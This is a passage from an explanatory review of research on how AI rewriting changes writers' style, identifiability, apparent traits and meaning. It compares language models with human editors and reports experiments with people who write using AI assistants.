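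The prompt mattered more. When Malik and Awan asked only for corrections to grammar and spelling, the counting classifier's score fell by 5 points on blogs and 3.7 on emails, though the drop on emails could have been due to chance. A conventional grammar corrector, which doesn't generate new text, lowered LUAR's score by 15 points on the blogs. A prompt to preserve the author's voice helped the counting classifier, but LUAR still lost most of its ability to recognise the writers.

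### Why the journalists remained identifiable

Each Reuters journalist in the collection covers a fixed beat. If only one of the 25 writes about airlines, that person probably wrote any article about an airline, and rewriting the article doesn't change its subject. Bloggers move between subjects, so a classifier has to rely more on how they write.

Rewriting changed the journalists' style. Malik and Awan also tried a classifier that used only function words, and its accuracy on the news articles fell substantially. LUAR lost only one point on the same articles, presumably because it could still use the subject matter to identify the writers. News prose may also already be close to what an assistant produces, which would leave less to change.

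The news result also shows that LUAR doesn't measure style alone. Malik and Awan chose it because shuffling the words of each text cut its accuracy from 71% to 20.5%, while the accuracy of MiniLM, a general-purpose model of meaning, fell only from 38.5% to 36%. This shows that LUAR relies on word order, but a classifier can rely on word order and still use the topic.

Emails contain a more obvious clue to the writer's identity, because people sign them. Removing sign-offs and quoted text lowered accuracy on the original emails from 94% to 85% for the counting classifier and from 71% to 58% for LUAR. With those removed, rewriting still lowered accuracy by 30 points for the counting classifier and 39 for LUAR, so the assistant's deletion of names can't explain the whole loss.

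### A style that has moved or a style that has gone

Both classifiers were trained only on original texts, so a uniform shift in style could lower their accuracy even if the writers remained as different from one another as before. The IER can't distinguish such a shift from a real loss of information.

Malik and Awan also tested LUAR on several pooled posts per writer, for 20 of the bloggers. With eight original posts each, it identified all 20. With rewritten posts, its accuracy levelled off at about 50% as more were added. They conclude that more text does not make the writers identifiable again. But random errors would tend to cancel out as posts accumulate, so the plateau suggests that rewriting shifts each writer's measured style in a consistent way, and an analyst who corrected for that shift might do better. The rewritten texts had also become more like one another, which probably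 contributes to the plateau.

Malik and Awan also warn of "double erasure", in which a rewritten text is hard to attribute to its author and hard to recognise as AI-assisted. How often this happens depends on the detector. When Shan and colleagues tried to tell AI-edited texts from untouched human ones, a classifier based on ordinary style features was right 69.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two versions of EditLens, a detector built for edited text, reached 87.8% and 93.1%.

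None of this shows whether a friend would recognise the writer. Friends know about the events in a story and may rely more on a favourite joke than on how often the writer uses "of". *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) similarly says that imitations may fail a machine's authorship test and still deceive human recipients.

### Traces of a native language

People who write in a second language often carry over habits from their first. Japanese, Chinese and Korean have no articles, for example, and their speakers tend to use "the" and "a" less often in English. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) tested whether these habits still show in research abstracts, where authors and editors have already removed most outright mistakes.

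Utami and Sasano collected 1,200 abstracts from the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on computational linguistics. For each of three eras (up to 2015, 2016 to 2022, and 2023 to 2025), they took 50 abstracts from each of eight groups: French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, American English and British English. They inferred the native language from the authors' names and institutions, so some labels may be wrong. They then trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, on 1,600 other abstracts to predict the native language.

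They report F1, which combines two kinds of success. Precision is the share of abstracts labelled Japanese that really are Japanese. Recall is the share of the Japanese abstracts that the classifier finds. F1 is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the newest era, the Qwen classifier found 15 of the 50 Japanese abstracts, a recall of 0.30, but it never labeled another group's abstract as Japanese, so its precision was 1. F1 is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.30 / 1.30 = 0.46. A plain average of precision and recall would be 0.65, which overstates the performance of a classifier that missed 35 of the 50. The overall score is the average F1 across the eight groups, and random guessing would score about 0.125.

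Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o then rewrote the abstracts. No model classified its own rewrites, so the last column below shows the Qwen classifier's results on Gemma's rewrites and the Gemma classifier's results on Qwen's.

| Era | Classifier | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by the other open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | Qwen3 | 0.726 | 0.462 | 0.372 |
| Up to 2015 | Gemma 3 | 0.715 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
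| 2016–2022 | Qwen3 | 0.637 | 0.436 | 0.348 |
| 2016–2022 | Gemma 3 | 0.614 | 0.413 | 0.456 |
| 2023–2025 | Qwen3 | 0.620 | 0.396 | 0.410 |
| 2023–2025 | Gemma 3 | 0.598 | 0.400 | 0.335 |

F1 fell by between 0.146 and 0.354, but every score stayed well above guessing. The originals also became harder to classify over time, mostly before ChatGPT. The change from the first era to the second was statistically significant, but the change from the second to the third was not. Utami and Sasano suspect that neural machine translation, which became widely available in 2016, caused the decline, but they acknowledge that changes in research topics and in exposure to English could have had the same effect.

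The three prompts asked the models to proofread the abstract, raise it to the standard of a high-quality publication, or fix its grammar, spelling and phrasing. Utami and Sasano averaged the results over the prompts, so their figures can't show how much harm a light correction does.

Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*. They hid the names of people and places in 450 essays by English learners from nine native-language groups, then asked GPT-4o to guess each writer's native language. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

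| Version of the essay | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% |
| Minimal corrections by a human expert | 85.1% |
| Minimal corrections by a specialised program | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to correct the grammar | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to rewrite but keep meaning and tone | 28.7% |

Removing the errors lowered identification by less than five points, so most of the evidence must come from other features of the writing. One Hindi speaker wrote, "Every English learner searches the way how to learn english". The human expert changed this to "searches for the way to learn English", which is grammatical but still sounds slightly foreign. GPT-4o mini's grammar correction has "searches for ways to learn English", and its full rewrite has "seeks ways to improve their skills". The same writer often introduces a claim with "As we know". The grammar correction kept this habit, but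 the full rewrite reduced it, and GPT-4o then guessed Chinese instead of Hindi.

The choice between the two kinds of correction matters for a writer who wants to fix mistakes without losing these traces, because a chat model told to correct grammar also changes phrasing that was never wrong.

### What a classifier does when it is unsure

The wrong guesses sometimes seem to show what a rewrite sounds like. After GPT-4o rewrote the oldest abstracts, the Qwen classifier labelled about 114 of the 400 as American English, up from 58. Utami and Sasano see this as consistent with writing tools leaning towards American English.

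Their figures for the newest abstracts don't fit that explanation as well. The published precision and recall imply that the classifier labelled about 168 of the 400 rewrites Korean, up from 106 before rewriting, and only about 97 American English. A more likely explanation is that the classifier tends to default to one label when the usual clues are missing, since it is hard to believe that GPT-4o writes English like a native Korean speaker.

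Uluslu and colleagues found such fallbacks in their own experiment. When GPT-4o was uncertain about a rewritten essay, it often guessed Spanish, while a second classifier, Qwen3.6-Plus, tended to guess Chinese. The essays were the same, so the difference must come from the classifiers. This is a reason to be cautious about any claim that rewriting makes people sound like a particular group.

### Age, party and personality

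In the second of their three studies, Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict writers' traits from original texts, then applied them to rewrites by GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3. The classifiers predicted age, gender and party from speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, personality from students' essays, empathy from reactions to news articles, and moral values from Facebook posts. The scores for personality, empathy and moral values came from questionnaires.

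The table gives F1 before and after rewriting. Its last column shows how much of the classifiers' lead over guessing disappeared.

| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Guessing | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
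| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The drops of 0.05 to 0.09 are large relative to the classifiers' weak performance on the original texts. For most traits, the classifiers lost between a third and a half of their predictive ability, and for age they lost nearly all of it. One exception, among the moral values, was how much writers valued care for others, which classifiers predicted slightly better from the rewrites (0.648) than from the originals (0.619).

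Sourati and colleagues then examined the texts that the classifiers had labelled correctly in the original but got wrong after GPT-3.5's rewrite. The classifiers tended to mislabel speakers as Democrats (d = 1.35), older (d = 1.09) and, more weakly, male (d = 0.37). In the other collections, they more often mislabelled writers as less extraverted, more open and more agreeable, with stronger moral concerns and mostly lower empathy. Sourati and colleagues conclude that language models impose a certain profile on people's writing.

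They may be right, since the lean appeared with all three models and with different prompts. But a fallback label would produce the same consistency, because the classifiers for each trait all learned from the same original texts. The meaning of "Democratic" and "older" also depends on the data. The speeches run from 1873 to 2017 (the 43rd to the 114th Congress), and the youngest age group is 27 to 40, so the result doesn't imply that a student's polished email will sound as if an older Democrat wrote it. A better test of that would be to ask people to guess writers' age and politics from drafts and rewrites.

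### Correlations that barely moved

In their third study, Sourati and colleagues looked for what caused these losses. They counted words in categories from standard psychological dictionaries, such as friends or religion, and correlated the counts with the writers' traits. A correlation of 0 means no link and 1 a perfect link. If a link was statistically significant in the originals but not in the rewrites, they counted it as erased.

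Under that rule, a tiny change in a correlation can count as a loss. In the original Facebook posts, people who valued loyalty used slightly more words about friends, with a correlation of 0.075. After GPT-3.5 rephrased the posts, the correlation was 0.060. The p-value, which is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed, rose from below 0.001 to 0.080, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the link counts as erased. After Gemini rephrased the posts, the correlation was also about 0.06, but the p-value was 0.002, so the link counts as preserved.

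A direct test would compare 0.075 with 0.060. With about 3,640 texts, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.03, so a change of 0.015 is weak evidence that anything was lost.

The p-value of 0.080 may be a copying error. A correlation of 0.060 in so many texts should be clearly significant, as it was for Gemini. Sourati and colleagues also report the same p-value and confidence interval (−0.005 to 0.115) for the link between extraversion and pronouns, which has a different correlation (0.055) and comes from a smaller collection.

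Other links weakened more convincingly after rewriting. Older members of Congress used fewer words about the future, but this correlation shrank from −0.09 to −0.037. The difference between men's and women's use of negative emotion words shrank from d = −0.25 to d = −0.09. The link between openness and long words fell from 0.089 in the original essays to about zero when GPT-3.5 rephrased them.

The strongest correlations changed little after rewriting. The correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words went from 0.190 to 0.199, and the one between valuing purity and using religious words went from 0.206 to 0.211. The use of religious words depends mostly on subject, so the second result resembles the Reuters result, in which a model changed people's style but kept their subjects.

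All of these correlations are low. A correlation of 0.075 accounts for about half a per cent of the variation between people (0.075² ≈ 0.006), so the word count would be almost useless for judging a given person even without rewriting. The loss matters more to researchers who compare thousands of texts.

### Less evidence about people, and more privacy

Sourati and colleagues call these cues double-edged because they are useful both to psychologists and to people who want to spy or discriminate. Among other harms, they warn that rewriting could make it harder to notice when someone is depressed or suicidal. Their results on this are mixed. They tested no clinical diagnoses, and the link between neuroticism and negative emotion words remained after rewriting with every model and prompt they list.

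The harm to forensic work is easier to see. Linguists compare a disputed text, such as a threatening letter, with texts that a suspect is known to have written. *idiolect* (Nini, 2026), a software package for this purpose, expresses the result as a likelihood ratio, according to its listing in the R-universe catalogue. The ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the suspect wrote the disputed text than if someone else did. A ratio of 100 supports the suspect's authorship, 1/100 counts against it, and 1 favours neither.

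Rewriting could make the ratio misleading as well as push it towards 1. If the suspect polished the letter with AI but not the emails used for comparison, the difference in style could count as evidence of innocence. If the suspect and the real author use the same assistant, their texts could look alike and produce a false match.

The case for privacy has become stronger as language models have become better at identifying people. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named the journalist Kelsey Piper each time she gave it an unpublished 150-word passage of her writing. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper adds that it also identified her from text she wrote in high school and from genres she had never published in. Tom Chivers of Semafor got the same result with a passage from his 2019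 book, but this is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the model's training data. The model failed to identify people who had published nothing under their real names. Piper worries that a company could soon paste a former employee's anonymous review into a model and learn who wrote it.

Polishing the review first would probably help against a program that relies on style. It would do less against the method in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), which uses language models to extract clues to identity from a person's posts, search for candidates with similar clues, and check the best matches. In the same paper, an AI agent with internet access also identified pseudonymous users of the technology forum Hacker News with high precision. The matching method works on text about a person as well as text by that person, so it can't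 depend on style alone. If a reviewer mentions a job title, an office and a month of departure, those details will still be in the review after an assistant polishes the sentences.

Even where style is the main clue, ordinary rewriting only partly hides the writer. Malik and Awan's pooled test still identified about half of the 20 bloggers, ten times the rate of guessing, without correcting for the rewriting. Someone who needs anonymity would do better with a rewrite aimed at the features that identify them. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built an AI agent that attributes news articles to their authors and gives its reasons. They turned those reasons into rewriting instructions, which made the authors harder to identify while keeping the meaning.

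Protection from discrimination is a more modest benefit, but it doesn't require anonymity. An applicant may be glad if an employer can't detect a foreign background from their English, even though their name is on the application. Uluslu and colleagues' figures show that a full rewrite hides this background much better than a minimal correction. But an employer's software may still guess. If it falls back on a default when the real clues are gone, it may treat the applicant as a member of another group and discriminate on that basis instead.

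## Language models compared with human editors on the same drafts

Professional editors also push prose towards a standard, which is partly why publishers pay them. A copyeditor would have removed some of the individuality that a language model removes from a draft. Judging the model fairly therefore requires knowing what a person would have changed in the same draft.

### What copyeditors do to style

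Linguists study editing by comparing manuscripts with the versions that editors prepared for publication. Kruger did this in *The effects of editorial intervention* and found that editing significantly affected features of explicitness, conventionality and simplicity. For example, an editor might make "she said he'd left" more explicit by changing it to "she said that he had left".

These effects can be modest. Bisiada, in *Universals of editing and translation*, measured 27 Harvard Business Review articles in German translation, before and after editors at its German sister magazine edited them. The last column gives the averages for edited articles that the German magazine's authors wrote in German.

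| Feature | Before editing | After editing | Articles written in German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.96 | 16.68 | 15.91 |
| Lexical diversity (share of different words in a 500-word stretch) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Letters per word | 6.13 | 6.15 | 6.14 |
| Common three-word phrases per 1,000 words | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Only the first two of these changes were statistically significant. The editors shortened sentences by 7%, and they had a reason to, because the magazine's style guide asks for simple language. Models lengthened sentences by the same percentage in the personal stories in van Nuenen's study.

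Human editing did not clearly make the articles more alike either. The standard deviations in Bisiada's results fell on 10 of 17 measures, rose on 6 and stayed the same on one, which could easily be chance with so few articles. Claude's rewrites of the personal stories varied less than the drafts on 78% of features.

Editors also leave some differences between groups of writers alone. Law (2019) found in *The role of editorial intervention in ongoing language variation and change* that editors in Australia and South Africa largely accepted authors' choices between forms like "the company's profits" and "the profits of the company". *Does editing matter?* (2019) compared academic writing in Black and White South African English, focusing on words that soften a claim and verbs of possibility such as "may". With a few exceptions, editors kept the Black South African patterns, but sometimes moved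 the White South African ones towards British usage. The stylistic distance between the two varieties stayed the same or grew.

A language model might plausibly change a draft more than a human editor would. Kruger's *A corpus-based study of the mediation effect in translated and edited language* found almost no effect that editing shared with translation. According to Bisiada, Kruger's explanation is that translators produce a new text while editors work on an existing one. A model that rewrites a draft also produces a new text, so it resembles the translator in this respect.

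### Eighty-six essays about self-driving cars

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared models and people directly, using a collection of essays from 2021, before ChatGPT. In the essays, 86 university students argued for or against self-driving cars in the style of a newspaper opinion piece. An expert gave each student feedback, ranging from word choice to evidence and reasoning, and the student then revised the essay.

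Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with one of five instructions: revise the essay in general, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, or expand on its ideas. The last two ask for new material, so they aren't rewriting in the usual sense. The general instruction allows the fairest comparison with the students, because they had much the same task.

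To measure how far the vocabulary moved, Abdulhai and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. In its usual form, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)]

Here P(w) is the word w's share of the draft, Q(w) is its share of the revision, and M(w) is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if both texts use the same words at the same rates, and 1 if they have no words in common. If someone replaces a quarter of a draft with words that it didn't contain, and none of the replaced words remain in the revision, the divergence is 0.25.

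The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Abdulhai and colleagues report distorted the essays least, averaged 0.476 with the general instruction. GPT-5 mini reached nearly three times the students' level, with many essays scoring above 0.7.

These scores are harder to convert into numbers of words, because Abdulhai and colleagues call their figures both divergences and distances, and the Jensen-Shannon distance is normally the square root of the divergence. A score of 0.476 corresponds to replacing nearly half the words in the example above if it is a divergence, but less than a quarter if it is a distance, since the divergence would then be 0.476² ≈ 0.23. The models changed the drafts more than the students did on either reading.

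The changes in grammar were also much larger than the students' own.

| Part of speech | Students' revisions | Models, general revision | Models, "minimal" edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | typically under 5% | +57 to +90% | +40 to +87% |
| Pronouns | typically under 5% | −40 to −60% | −31 to −56% |

Fewer pronouns and more adjectives make an essay less personal and more like a report. One student joked in a draft that self-driving cars might sound like something out of "Back to the Future". When asked to expand the essay, Gemini replaced the film reference with "what once seemed like futuristic fiction", which keeps the point about technology but could have been written by almost anyone.

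The models' edits made positive words 37 to 54% more frequent and negative words 24 to 38% more frequent, while the students again changed little. Part of this increase may come from replacing pronouns with nouns and adjectives. The counts use a list that links words to emotions, and pronouns are unlikely to be on it, so these replacements give a text more chances to match the list even if the writer's feelings haven't changed.

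### What the "minimal" and "grammar" edits show

Abdulhai and colleagues found that even minimal edits, which they describe as making "only necessary corrections", transformed the essays. However, the prompt in their appendix reads, "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." This limits the essay's length but not the amount of change, so a model could replace every sentence and still comply. The three models' average scores for word change were between 0.570 and 0.616, higher than Claude's score for a general revision. These figures can't show whether a model would obey a request to change as little as possible.

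The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar," was closer to its name. However, the models also received the expert's feedback, which covered the argument as well as the language, so Abdulhai and colleagues repeated the test without it. They took the lists of numbers used to calculate similarity scores, reduced them to two dimensions, and measured how far each essay moved on the resulting map of meaning. The average shift was between 0.010 and 0.013 without the feedback and about three times as large with it (0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini). When the texts were converted to numbers with a second model, the shifts were 0.04 to 0.05 for the grammar edits and 0.23 to 0.35 for the "minimal" ones.

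A writer who wants light editing is therefore better off asking for grammar corrections and leaving out any comments about content. Even then, the edit can still change the meaning. In one published example, a student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude's grammar edit changed these to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and "America is not ready for self-driving cars until we can implement them efficiently".

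The edit made the conclusion firmer by removing "perhaps". It also added a condition, which implies that the cars will be welcome later. Most seriously, it reversed the reason. If the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, that is an argument for the cars, but the edited text uses it to support a conclusion against them. The expert's comments might explain the new condition, but they hardly explain the reversal, and correcting the student's grammar didn't require it.

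### Whether the meaning survives

Van Nuenen reports that rewriting largely preserves meaning, as do Sourati and colleagues, while Abdulhai and colleagues report that it changes meaning significantly. They all use the same kind of measurement, and their numbers conflict less than their conclusions.

The two studies compare rewrites with different things. Van Nuenen's study finds that a draft and its rewrite are more similar than two random stories. Abdulhai and colleagues ask whether a model moves an essay further from its draft than the writer's own revision did. A rewrite can be far closer to its draft than to any other text and still differ from it more than the writer's revision does.

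Converting one measure into the other makes this clearer. If each text's list of numbers has a length of 1, as is common, the distance d between two texts follows from their similarity s:

d² = 2(1 − s)

A distance of 0.3, which is typical of the "minimal" edits, corresponds to a similarity of 0.955, above van Nuenen's highest average of 0.90. The conversion is rough, because a two-dimensional map hides some of the movement and different models produce different scores. But a text that shifts by what looks like a large distance on the map can still have a high similarity score.

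The similarity score may barely fall when a rewrite changes an essay's conclusion, for example by dropping a "not". If an essay has 30 unrelated sentences that count equally, and a model replaces the last one with another unrelated sentence, the score falls only to 29/30, or about 0.97. Reversing a conclusion about self-driving cars would probably lower the score even less, because the new conclusion is still about self-driving cars.

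Counting words has the same weakness. "The perks do not outweigh the cons" and "the cons do not outweigh the perks" contain exactly the same words, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is zero. Deleting one "perhaps" from a long essay also gives a divergence close to zero.

The lists of numbers can reflect tone and wording as well as content, so a more formal rewrite may change an essay's position on the map even if every claim stays the same. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models' revisions all moved in a similar direction, into an area with no human essays, while the students' revisions moved in many directions. This is good evidence that the models made the essays more alike in some way, but weaker evidence that they made the essays argue the same thing.

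The best evidence that the models changed arguments comes from the examples, which vary in seriousness. One student listed four objections to self-driving cars, granted that both sides had valid points, and supported the cars. GPT-5 mini's general revision kept that position but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is "imperfect" and needs development and regulation. It also added a claim the student had not made, that continued investment and deployment were "the responsible course". In the revision, the writer seems less troubled by the objections and more willing to recommend a policy.

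Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed students' conclusions, but for these essays the claim rests on a qualitative reading, so it doesn't show how likely a model is to change a writer's conclusion. A claim-by-claim comparison, like the one Guidroz and colleagues used for simplified texts, would be a better test than similarity scores or selected examples. It would need to record whether each claim remains and how firmly the writer makes it.

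The dispute is partly about what "meaning" includes. The similarity scores are reasonable evidence that rewriting usually preserves the subject and the main events, but they are little evidence that it preserves what the writer believes, how strongly and for what reasons. This matters most in arguments, where a word like "perhaps" can be part of the writer's opinion.

Human editors also change meaning. Wates and Campbell (2007), in *Author's version vs. publisher's version*, reviewed 189 journal articles in an informal study for Blackwell Publishing, which had an interest in showing that its copyediting was useful. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *copyediting and open access repositories* (2011), 42.7% of the changes concerned references, 34.5% were typographical, grammatical or stylistic, and 5.5% altered the meaning of the text, though none materially altered an article's conclusions.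 The 5.5% is a share of changes, not of articles, and some of those changes presumably corrected the author's errors. Still, a grammar edit that reverses a writer's reason clearly falls short of the standard these editors set.

Phil Davis, a blogger at The Scholarly Kitchen, also describes spending hours with a co-author undoing a copyeditor's work, including a dispute over "since" and "because". They knew what had changed and could reverse it, which is harder for someone who receives a clean new version from a chatbot and doesn't compare it with the draft.

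### How professional editors compare

The students in Abdulhai and colleagues' study are imperfect stand-ins for editors because they were revising their own work. They knew what they had meant, and they may have been attached to their sentences or short of time. Their small changes could reflect a lack of effort as much as restraint, and a professional editor might have cut or reordered far more. All the essays were about self-driving cars, so the models may have changed them in similar ways partly because of how these models usually write about that topic. The three models were small or already old by 2026, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models.

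Comparisons with more experienced editors give a similar result for the amount of change. In *Beemo* (2024), expert editors and two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, edited the same machine-written drafts. The models made more extensive edits than their prompts specified and were less consistent than the experts.

In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) had six open-weight models revise human translations from English into 54 languages and varieties. Human editors had also revised these translations, changing 42.8% of the passages on average.

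The models also revised different passages. Human editors tended to rework passages that followed the English too literally, while the models tended to leave those unchanged and rework idiomatic ones. This is worrying for style, because idiomatic phrasing often reflects a translator's personal choice.

The original human translations scored 3.0 on an automatic error scale from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). Revision by the largest Gemma 4 model improved the score to between 2.8 and 2.9, but revision by every other model made it slightly or considerably worse. The scale uses the human editors' final version as its reference, so it may undervalue good changes that the editors didn't think of.

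However, a larger edit is not necessarily worse. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) compared GPT-4 with volunteer editors on 200 Wikipedia passages that broke the site's neutrality rule. Excluding very common words, GPT-4 added or removed an average of 13.9 words per passage, compared with 3.8 for the volunteers. It removed 79% of the words that the volunteers removed, but only 37% of its own removals matched theirs. In one passage, the volunteer only deleted "unfortunately", while GPT-4 deleted it and made many other changes.

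Telling GPT-4 to change only what was necessary helped to a limited extent. With a simple prompt, the share of its removals that matched the volunteers' rose from 37 to 47%, but the share of the volunteers' removals that it also made fell from 77 to 67%.

When 147 Americans compared GPT-4's edits with the volunteers' without knowing which were which, they chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time. They also found it more fluent in 65% of comparisons with the simple prompt, and in 57% when GPT-4 had first written a critique of the passage. With the simple prompt, they judged GPT-4 no more likely than the volunteers to have added or removed information. The participants were ordinary readers, and Wikipedia editors might have objected to the unnecessary changes.

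GPT-4 was also sometimes more careful about meaning. One passage stated that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The volunteer strengthened the claim by changing this to "treats", while one of GPT-4's versions used the more cautious "claims to treat".

Readers' preference for the larger edits doesn't show that such edits improve personal writing. A Wikipedia article isn't supposed to sound like its author, so an editor doesn't need to preserve the author's style. The students' essays were opinion pieces, and a stranger who found the revised versions more fluent couldn't tell which opinions, doubts and jokes had been removed.

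## Experiments with people who write with an AI assistant

In the rewriting experiments described so far, researchers chose the prompts and kept whatever the model returned. People who write with an assistant decide what to ask for and what to accept. Unlike strangers, they can also tell what a rewrite has removed from their work, and can put it back. Experiments with them therefore show how much the model still influences the text after writers have made these decisions.

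These experiments also cover uses other than rewriting. In drafting, the model writes a text from notes or a short request, and the person may then revise it (post-editing). With suggestions, the person writes and the model offers the next few words or the next sentence. Only rewriting starts from a finished human draft, so the writer has to protect a style that is already in the text. Writers who want a model's draft to sound personal have to add their style themselves.

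### A trial with 100 essay writers

In one part of their study, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini to use however they liked.

A small pilot had suggested that people with access either use the model a lot or hardly at all, so the researchers divided the 55 participants into two groups before analysing the results. They counted people as light users if they reported that the model had generated less than 40% of their essay and the chat logs were consistent with this. There were 27 heavy users and 28 light users, 12 of whom refused to let the model generate any of the essay.

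Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than the control group found theirs. The published test statistics correspond to a Cohen's d of about 0.5 for creativity and about 1.4 for voice, and the difference in voice is very large. Heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group and reported struggling about as much to write them. The groups were small, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction. Light users gave much the same answers as the control group.

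GPT-4o then classified each essay as arguing for, arguing against or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, not the percentage of heavy users who switched to a neutral position. The published test result (t = −2.44) fits shares of roughly 42% in the control group and 71% among heavy users, if the test compared those shares directly. An increase from 10% to 17% would be about as large in relative terms, but it would not have been significant with so few people.

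GPT-4o mini's tendency to give balanced answers may have contributed. In one published chat, a participant asked how money leads to happiness, and the model began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted".

But heavy use may not have caused the neutrality. Access to the model was random, but participants chose how much to use it, and Abdulhai and colleagues state that they split the group by this choice. Someone with no firm view on money and happiness might be more willing to leave the essay to a model, and would probably have written a neutral essay anyway. Forming the groups before the analysis prevents researchers from picking the split with the most striking result, but it doesn't make the groups comparable. The randomised comparison is between all 55 people with access and the 45 without. If the light users wrote as they would have without AI, the average effect of access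 would be only about half the effect on heavy users.

The loss of voice is harder to explain by the kind of people who chose to use the model heavily, because anyone who lets a model write at least 40% of an essay has an obvious reason to feel that it isn't in their voice.

The light users' essays resembled the control group's on average, but some light users still replaced sentences of their own with the assistant's wording. One pasted in a draft and asked how to make its thinking clearer. The draft gave "laughing at a great joke with family" as an example of happiness that "requires no capital". GPT-4o mini suggested a sentence about "witnessing breathtaking moments" and "simply enjoying nature", which bring joy "without any financial investment". The final essay uses that wording and leaves out the joke.

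### What writers accept

In a much larger experiment, writers approved most of what a model gave them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, gave 1,501 adults in the UK three political propositions each. For each proposition, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the list or the finished paragraph. The writers edited the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then chose between the edited version and their own.

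Writers edited the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were minor. Even when the model was given only a number and had to make up the reasons, writers changed fewer than 30% of its paragraphs. They preferred the model's version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%. Just over half of those who preferred the model's version said they did so because it reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

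Convenience can't fully explain this preference, because the writers had already finished their own paragraphs. The low editing rate is weaker evidence about ordinary life, because participants in an online study have less reason to fix a slightly wrong sentence than someone writing to a colleague or neighbour.

Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI, with about ten readers for each paragraph. The table gives the average size of the change in their ratings for 20 qualities such as clarity, confidence and anger, in points on 100-point scales.

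| What the model received | Average change |
|---|---|
| Only the writer's rating | 10.5 |
| The list of reasons | 10.2 |
| The finished paragraph, with a request to "improve" it | 6.0 |
| The finished paragraph, with a request to "rewrite" it | 4.8 |

Rewriting changed readers' impressions of a writer about half as much as drafting did. Giving the model the list of reasons hardly helped more than giving it only the number, so a model seems to need the writer's actual sentences, not just the content, to give a similar impression of the person. These averages include changes that most writers would welcome, such as clearer paragraphs.

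AI assistance also made the writers seem more alike. Readers' ratings varied significantly less for the AI-assisted paragraphs on 22 of the 29 qualities measured. For confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5. Writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unconfident gained about 18 points, while those who had already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. Chance may explain part of this difference, since a paragraph that gets unusually low ratings once would tend to get higher ratings from new readers anyway. But chance would not explain why the overall spread shrank.

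Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made political opinions seem more extreme, by 4.5 points, whereas heavy users in the essay trial were more likely to be neutral. The tasks may explain the difference. The British writers in Röttger's study had already taken a position, and the model wrote confident prose supporting it. The essay writers could ask the model an open question and get a survey of both sides. If so, models have no general tendency to make people's writing more moderate or more radical. A writer who states a position in the prompt risks seeming more extreme, while one who doesn't risks seeming more neutral.

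Most of the British writers said they would not want AI to make their views seem more extreme. To find out whether writers were unaware of the problem, Röttger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 669 new writers and added pop-up warnings. Some warnings said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, others that it tends to make writing clearer, and others mentioned both effects. Writers had to acknowledge the message before editing and again before choosing a version. No warning reliably changed how often they edited the text or preferred the model's version.

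Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference. That is plausible, but the warnings gave writers only the general knowledge that models tend to exaggerate, which may not be enough to spot the exaggerated sentence in a paragraph they have just read.

### Making a model's draft sound like oneself

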